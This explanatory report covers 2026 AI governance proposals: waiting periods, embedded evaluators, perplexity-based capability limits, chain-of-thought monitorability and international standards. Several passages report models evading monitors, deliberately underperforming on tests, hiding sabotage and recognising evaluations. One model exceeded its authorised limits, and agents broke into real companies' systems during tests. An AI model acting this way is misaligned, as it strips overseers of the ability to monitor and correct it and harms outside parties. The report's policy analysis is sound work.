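For the step from A to B, the delay is 60 × (1 − 2/3), or 20 days. The delay is longer when the new model speeds up research more. If D made research 60 times as fast instead of six, the company could build E in 6 days without a wait, but would need 62 days with one. The rule therefore adds little delay while progress is steady and the most when a new model suddenly makes research much faster, which is the situation Amodei fears.

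In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. They too say the effect is small because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would gain only about 190 days. The waiting period therefore cannot provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for unless the agency extends it considerably or the capability thresholds add much more delay.

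Besides delaying superintelligence, a wait lets people study a model before it helps to design its successor. A model with hidden aims could do lasting damage in that role, because it might pass those aims on or sabotage the safety work. Sixty days of inspection could therefore be valuable even if they delayed superintelligence by only a few weeks, provided that the inspectors could find the problem and someone then acted on it.

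How well this works depends on details that Amodei's outline leaves open. annawang (2026) works through several in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post published before his essay. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set waiting period ended. Training could continue meanwhile, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The post suggests starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, because some problems take longer to surface, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory.

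annawang's version would also compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise a developer could make many small improvements, none of them "significant", and never have to wait at all. The exemption for safety work needs similar care. A better method of catching reward hacking makes a model safer, but it also makes it more useful, so a company could describe a lot of capability research as safety research.

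Some people doubt that the loop is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR, which guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The article also presents the opposing case from the technologist Ramez Naam and others. They argue that AI still automates only short pieces of the research process, that each increase in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, and that further acceleration would take exponentially more money and computing power. If Naam is right, successive models will differ only modestly in how much they speed up research, and by the formula above a waiting period would place very little burden on the companies. It would therefore be a fairly undemanding precaution for people who are unsure about the danger.

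In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports laws against handing control of AI development to AI, but fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead people to treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect. Amodei distinguishes in principle between giving AI control and using its help, but his waiting period would keep a new model out of all capability research, including work in which it only helped a human programmer. A narrower rule would have to define how much human direction is enough, and a company could evade that definition much more easily than a waiting period.

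### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under his September proposal, they would have access to company offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could investigate incidents. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. They could publish their findings, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

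Shared outside evaluators could address the information problem in an assurance game. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will show a rival its training runs, but each could let the same evaluators check whether it was keeping its promises. The evaluators would tell each company only whether the other was keeping its promises.

METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn is the best test so far, although METR began it a few weeks before Amodei made the commitment. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's risk report, which an evaluator with no real independence would probably not have done. But Anthropic's redactions limited what outsiders could check. Hyperdimensional reports that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, then criticised the study for a lack of rigour, which it blames largely on the redactions. If evaluators are meant to reassure rivals, it is a serious problem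 when the published evidence does not convince people at rival companies.

Zvi writes that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them "the full promise of employee-like access". He thinks even a well-meaning lab has intellectual property to protect, and he does not accuse the labs of bad faith. The constraint is real, because the details that would prove how fast a lab is moving could also help a competitor move faster. Evaluators could share those details only with each other and a government agency, but the public would then have to trust all of them.

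The comparison with banks is also limited because a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas an evaluator who enters by invitation depends on the company's goodwill. Amodei's law would make access compulsory for every frontier company. Anthropic's October draft would have let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still be lenient.

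### Anthropic's own measures

Along with the principles, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic had taken alone. He calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The most conspicuous part of the plan is a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next frontier model. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It wants the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and the company says it will wait longer if its safeguards are not good enough by January.

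Anthropic is also trying its own waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model for safety and security work but not for research into more capable models. Amodei admits that this is far shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests but leaves little time to study how a model behaves over a task that lasts several days.

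Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are following, including several of its most senior capability leads. It has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The transfers may matter more than the delay, because a company can make up a six-week delay by working faster afterwards, but not easily while its best capability researchers are working on something else.

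One critic on X accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the delay as "heroic moral restraint". In late October, Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, saying it was to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei's account a month later added alignment as a reason. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he insists no security incident, or credible worry about one, prompted the decision. Outsiders cannot rule out that the model was simply late, but the earlier disclosure shows that Anthropic did not invent the security reason for the essay.

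The announcement also did not seem to hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, eleven days after it went public. This is weak evidence of the announcement's effect, because share prices move for many reasons, but it suggests that a leading company can delay a model without its share price falling.

### Too weak, or a gift to incumbents

Many people who worry about extinction think the plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts don't expect it to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, replied to Amodei that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi's *Quickly, There's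 No Time* reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace. On that timetable, Congress might not pass a law in time, and a developer would complete only a handful of 60-day waits.

Amodei rejects a halt, but he could reply that his principles could lead to much stricter limits than his numbers would. An agency that kept extending the waiting period, or set a safety requirement that no company could yet meet, would in effect halt frontier development in the United States. How strict the law turned out to be would depend on who ran the agency and how much evidence it needed before acting.

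That discretion alarms critics on the other side. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control its kill switch. He also says that when rules target companies with "armies of lawyers," those incumbents get to write the rules and shut everyone else out. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

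The charge has some merit. Anthropic is a frontier developer proposing rules for frontier developers, and its October draft would have made it very hard for the government to block a model. But several of Amodei's proposals would hurt the company. They would exempt small firms, keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they had followed every rule, and leave them subject to stricter state laws as well as the federal one. An industry that had captured its regulator would normally seek protection from both liability and stricter state laws.

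The waiting period is also poorly suited to protecting the leading developer. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's version does, the leader would have to wait while the others caught up. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so 60 to 90 days is a large part of any lead. The critic on X instead concluded that Anthropic is behind and wants its rivals to wait for it. Public scores do not support that, since Claude Fable 5.2 was at or near the top of the main indexes in November, though rivals may have stronger unreleased models.

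Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify, have more reason to worry about the plan. The financial commentator Ed Dowd likened Amodei's proposals to a monopoly setting standards that open-source rivals would have to meet. Some of those standards might be impossible for open-weight developers because, unlike companies that run their own models, they cannot monitor users or withdraw access once they have published the weights, and anyone can train the safeguards away. A threshold that required reliable protection against misuse could therefore amount to a ban on open models at that level. Whether that is a flaw or a benefit depends on how dangerous such models would be. A law could reduce the suspicion of self-interest by letting someone other than Anthropic decide.

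Others object that the law would bind only American companies. Amodei answers with export controls. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres from there, and make it harder for Chinese developers to steal weights or train on the outputs of American models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The waiting period's modest effect also helps his case. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a total delay of about four months. If so, it would use up a little over half of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. The delay of a year or two that Amodei originally hoped for would use up the whole lead, unless export controls widened it or China slowed down too.

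## OpenAI's proposed capability limits

Amodei was not the only chief executive to propose rules on 30 November 2026. A few hours after his essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter proposal of their own, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Amodei's plan mostly concerns how fast companies may move, while Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on how capable AI may become. Their post on OpenAI's website sets out two principles for shared standards:

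1. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable themselves.
2. Developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

The second principle would apply sooner. In a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that alignment and the difficulty of monitoring models would constrain progress first. He added that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be, and called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

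### Why limit AI that is perfectly aligned?

Altman and Brockman think AI capability would need a limit even if someone worked out how to align very capable systems, because something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Most people who want a limit want one because nobody knows how to align such systems.

A perfectly aligned system would stop when its users told it to, but they might not know when to tell it. For example, if a government asked such a system to redesign the national power grid, the system might produce a plan that human engineers would need a century to check. Officials could still reject the plan, but they would have no good basis for doing so. If they approved every plan because the earlier ones had worked, the system would end up making the decisions without ever disobeying anyone.

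Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and Brockman strongly oppose this kind of gradual handover. Altman warned that companies could transfer control by accident as well as on purpose, and that competition adds to the pressure to do so. He compared people who had lost their agency to Labradors.

People in that position would still be alive, so a limit on AI that really is aligned would mainly protect human agency. A limit would reduce extinction risk mostly by providing a margin for error. Nobody could confirm that a system was perfectly aligned without understanding what it was doing, and a limit would keep AI at a level where developers could still catch a mistake. But if well-built AI is one of the best defences against dangerous AI, as Amodei argues, a limit that only careful developers obeyed would weaken that defence.

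### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability limits by perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for perplexity on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it did not see in training:

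perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. Suppose a text has four tokens:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative log probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Average | | 1.151 |

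The perplexity is exp(1.151), or about 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.151 in the example and would be 0 for a perfect predictor. Pachocki gives these values for OpenAI's models, on the company's main test set:

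| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

(The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms.) The typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved the mathematics problems. Pachocki argues that small improvements in prediction have repeatedly come with large new abilities.

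Pachocki also expects the improvements to come faster. OpenAI's researchers had posed open mathematics problems to their models for more than a year before the models suddenly began answering them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve quickly enough to keep up. He therefore wants developers to commit to not crossing a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

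If developers kept to it, this proposal would halt stronger pretraining until a condition was met. It is therefore potentially much stricter than Amodei's waiting period, and closer to his proposed capability thresholds.

Perplexity is a practical basis for such a limit because developers can monitor it during training. Pretraining consists largely of adjusting a model to lower its perplexity, so they can stop the run when it reaches the limit. With other tests, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have finished building it.

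Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. In October, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told staff that Microsoft had built a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. (A base model is what pretraining produces, before any further training.) If he is right, a cap on computing power low enough to stop OpenAI's model could have let an equally strong one through.

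### What the score misses

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky put the second point more bluntly in a comment Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" it. A score of 0.70 may be a good sign that a new ability is coming, but it does not show whether that ability will be dangerous. Pachocki's essay also gives no human score, so it is unclear how a perplexity limit would specify how far AI may exceed people.

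A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Zvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have restrained almost none of that progress. A company that reached the limit today could likewise keep improving its models by other means, so the proposal would have to rely heavily on the "other evaluations".

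Scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the text in the earlier example the same probability, 1%, but its tokenizer splits the text into two tokens instead of four. The second model predicts the text as well as the first, but its log-perplexity is 2.30 instead of 1.15, and its perplexity is 10 instead of 3.16.

Suleyman suggested a remedy, bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

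bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the whole text) / number of bytes in the text

If the text is 20 bytes long, both models score 0.33. Zvi says OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A bits-per-byte score would still depend on the test text. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. A developer that trained heavily on code could presumably score better than a more capable rival that did not. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve, which improves steeply in 2026, is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but says OpenAI admits that its test sample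 is small.

The significance of a given improvement is also unclear. No model can reach a log-perplexity of 0, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, a model that went from 0.76 to 0.70 would eliminate 38% of its avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would eliminate only 13%. Pachocki expects small gains to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. If he is right, thresholds at equal intervals would allow increasingly large leaps between safety checks.

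InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's private code. Microsoft, which owns a stake in OpenAI and uses the same tokenizer, is a partial exception because it got permission to run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Two companies can therefore compare scores directly if one lets the other use its test, but Suleyman called Microsoft's access a special case.

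### Monitorability as the first test

Altman and Brockman propose that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The reasoning is the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a person or another AI system can catch it.

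This safeguard has already proved useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened in the Hugging Face attack. But the safeguard depends on models writing down what they are really doing. Gizmodo reports that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

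When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Researchers used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could alter their written reasoning when told to. For chains of thought of moderate length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model with that much control over its reasoning can more easily leave out whatever a monitor checks for. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra acted without writing any reasoning.

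OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed messages inside innocent-looking text.

Astra's design alarmed several safety experts, who mainly feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. In part of the model, information passes through the same layers several times without the model writing anything down. Kahn cites studies in which such "looped" models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if reports of the design were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep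 the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. According to Sify, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed that looping caused the decline.

The cause matters because a ban on looping would be fairly simple to write but would achieve little if models become harder to monitor just by becoming more capable. Either way, keeping reasoning readable may mean giving up a large saving in computing power. A company that does so will worry that its rivals won't, which is a good reason for a shared rule. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

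### Would the test have stopped Astra?

The test might never have applied to Astra. In late November, almost three months after Astra's release, Pachocki still described the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as lying ahead. If companies set the first threshold in that range, Astra could have gone ahead however hard it was to monitor.

If the threshold had been lower, the result would have depended on how the standard defined monitorability. Under a rule that each model must be at least as easy to monitor as the one before, Astra would have failed if monitoring included its written reasoning, but might have passed if monitoring covered only its actions. Forkast reports that OpenAI found Astra's actions alone easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

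OpenAI could also argue that Astra should pass because it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. The simulation is relevant to ordinary use, but the adversarial tests matter more for loss of control, because a model trying to escape human control would also try to evade its monitors. A monitorability test strict enough to guard against that should have stopped Astra, at least until OpenAI had a better way to monitor it.

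OpenAI's behaviour since then does not suggest that it applies such a test to itself. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two weeks before Altman and Brockman's post. It was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He thinks OpenAI has no apparent plan to fix the monitoring problem. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research, and it is investigating methods that examine a model's internal activity instead of its chain of thought. The company did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but because the model exceeded its authorised limits. So far, OpenAI has responded to falling monitorability with more safeguards and research, but has still released the models.

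A standard that makes permission to train a stronger model depend on readable reasoning could also make that reasoning less trustworthy, because developers would have an incentive to train models to write reasoning that looks clear and harmless. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Forkast reports that evaluators at Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more.

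### A measure without a number or an enforcer

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. They also leave the role of governments open. Pachocki had been more specific in September, when he called for thresholds that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, according to TechRadar's *We can’t control AI if we can’t control where it gets its information from*.

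Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future, and that every frontier lab should commit to the same. But without a numerical limit, a company could make that commitment sincerely, assume that its next model falls below the limit, and never conclude that it should stop.

Publishing scores can still be useful even if different companies' scores are not comparable, because a sudden improvement in one company's scores would warn outsiders that its models were about to become more capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track" and to set limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that it was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it was much better than computing power. Researchers at Google DeepMind were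 less enthusiastic, saying that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Microsoft has promised to keep sharing its progress on a common test set, and Zvi has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. He notes that Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait, because companies that have just gone public face restrictions on what they disclose, and Anthropic's quiet period lasts until 14 December. Nathan Calvin also wants Anthropic to release its scores, and suspects that METR saw equivalent figures in the evidence Anthropic redacted.

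Scores would do more to restrain a race if companies could trust each other's scores. Embedded evaluators could make them trustworthy by testing each company's base model on the same secret text and reporting the results in bits per byte. But trustworthy scores would not restrain a company that prefers to race, and antitrust law would still be an obstacle to an agreement on limits.

A government could solve both problems by writing the limit into law. Amodei has proposed a law with capability thresholds but has not specified them, while OpenAI has proposed a way to measure thresholds but no law. An agency could combine the two proposals by using perplexity as one of several triggers for a review and requiring the developer to prove that people could still monitor the model. The agency would still have to choose the perplexity threshold, with little evidence about which abilities models would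 have past it.

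## International safety standards

A threshold written into American law would not bind a developer in another country. An international safety standard could set the same minimum for every frontier developer. Raising the minimum matters because one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A shared standard would also make companies easier to compare. Each company now writes its own framework, so "below the threshold" means something different at each one.

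A binding standard also makes caution less costly. In the invented prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, each did better by 12 if it raced, whatever the other did. A standard changes that if

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from racing.

If regulators caught every violation, a penalty of 13 would be enough to deter them. If they caught one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 48, the total a company expects to earn when both companies hold back. A voluntary standard carries no penalty, so it doesn't change a prisoner's dilemma. It can still help in an assurance game if it gives each company evidence about the others.

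The European Union already has a binding AI law. The alternatives are a voluntary accord in the United States, a proposed American standards body, a planned G20 agreement, and a network of government testing institutes.

| Instrument | Who has to comply | What they must show | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest models on the EU market, wherever they are based | That they have assessed and reduced serious risks | The EU's AI Office | Fines, or removal of the model from the market |
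| White House Accord | Six US companies, voluntarily | That their internal controls work | An outside auditor for each company | Nothing specified |
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers whose models exceed set benchmark scores | That a model passes tests before release | The body, with federal agencies | Nothing at first, later no release in the US |
| G20 compact | Undecided | Undecided, beyond four principles | Independent experts | Undecided |
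| Network of institutes | Nobody | Nothing | Each national institute | Nothing |

### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic steps of arithmetic. A common approximation is

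training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A model half that size, trained on the same data, would fall just below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold, and it may need to because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power.

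Developers of these models must run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These requirements also apply to developers who publish their models' weights.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they write their own criteria for what is acceptable. The companies' earlier frameworks have the same weakness.

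The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests and require a developer to reduce a risk. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines for poor safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, which could easily be less than the value of releasing a leading model first. Losing the European market would probably cost the company more than the fine.

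The Commission's AI Office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Others received questions about copyright. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

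The safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A request for information is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

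The EU AI Act is the only instrument in the table that lets an authority fine both American and Chinese developers today. Its main gap for extinction risk is in how it covers unreleased models. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

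That dispute matters because the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests, as did one that Google disclosed in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, by the journalist Joana Soares (2026), reports that a Gemini model guessed credentials and entered the systems of three real companies. Even if Regnier is right, the Commission would be acting after a model had escaped. The threat of withdrawal from the market is also weak against a model that is not for sale. A company could keep its most capable model in-house and use it to build the next one, and the Commission might have to win a legal argument before it could intervene.

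The AI Office has only about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. US export control orders delayed its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model by months, and an EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again. The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, but these will be of little use if the US government blocks the models' export.

### The White House Accord

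On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that on the same day Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Despite its name, the Accord therefore covers ordinary frontier models as well as any future superintelligence.

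The Accord is a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company agrees to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
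3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The Accord has two strengths. It covers training, which is when the break-ins occurred. It also includes Meta and xAI, whose willingness to hold back was more in doubt than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

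Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Accord contains no threshold and no promise to stop. If an auditor found that a company's controls were failing, the company would have to fix them but could keep training in the meantime. The Accord lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats as dangers but does not list loss of control, although monitoring alignment might help to prevent it.

The Accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore both pass very different tests. The signatories agreed to meet and develop shared standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until they are codified, a company that breaks the Accord risks little except damage to its reputation.

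### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed something stronger in July, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis writes that AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's money, so it could afford top researchers and enough computing power for large tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

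The body would classify a model as "Frontier-class" if it exceeded certain scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This would cover capable models that are efficient enough to fall below the EU's computing threshold. However, a developer could make its model do badly on the benchmarks to escape the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that models can sometimes underperform when prompted to do so. Hassabis expects the label to carry prestige, which would give companies a reason to seek it.

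At first, developers would volunteer frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before being released in the United States. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

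Trying out the tests before making them compulsory makes sense, but Hassabis does not explain how anyone would establish that a test is robust against a model more capable than the people who wrote the test. If nobody can, the compulsory stage might never begin, or might begin with tests that give false reassurance. A review in the last month before release also comes too late to catch dangers from internal use, unlike the assessments in Amodei's plan.

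The proposed US body's influence abroad would depend on access to the American market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* finds no other incentive in the plan for foreign developers to submit to the body, and notes that China has instead called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. A Chinese company that sold nothing in the United States could ignore the US body without penalty. Hassabis hopes an American system will be a starting point for shared international standards.

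### Britain's G20 compact

The British government wants to begin with an agreement among countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* confirms that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. He has set out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
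2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

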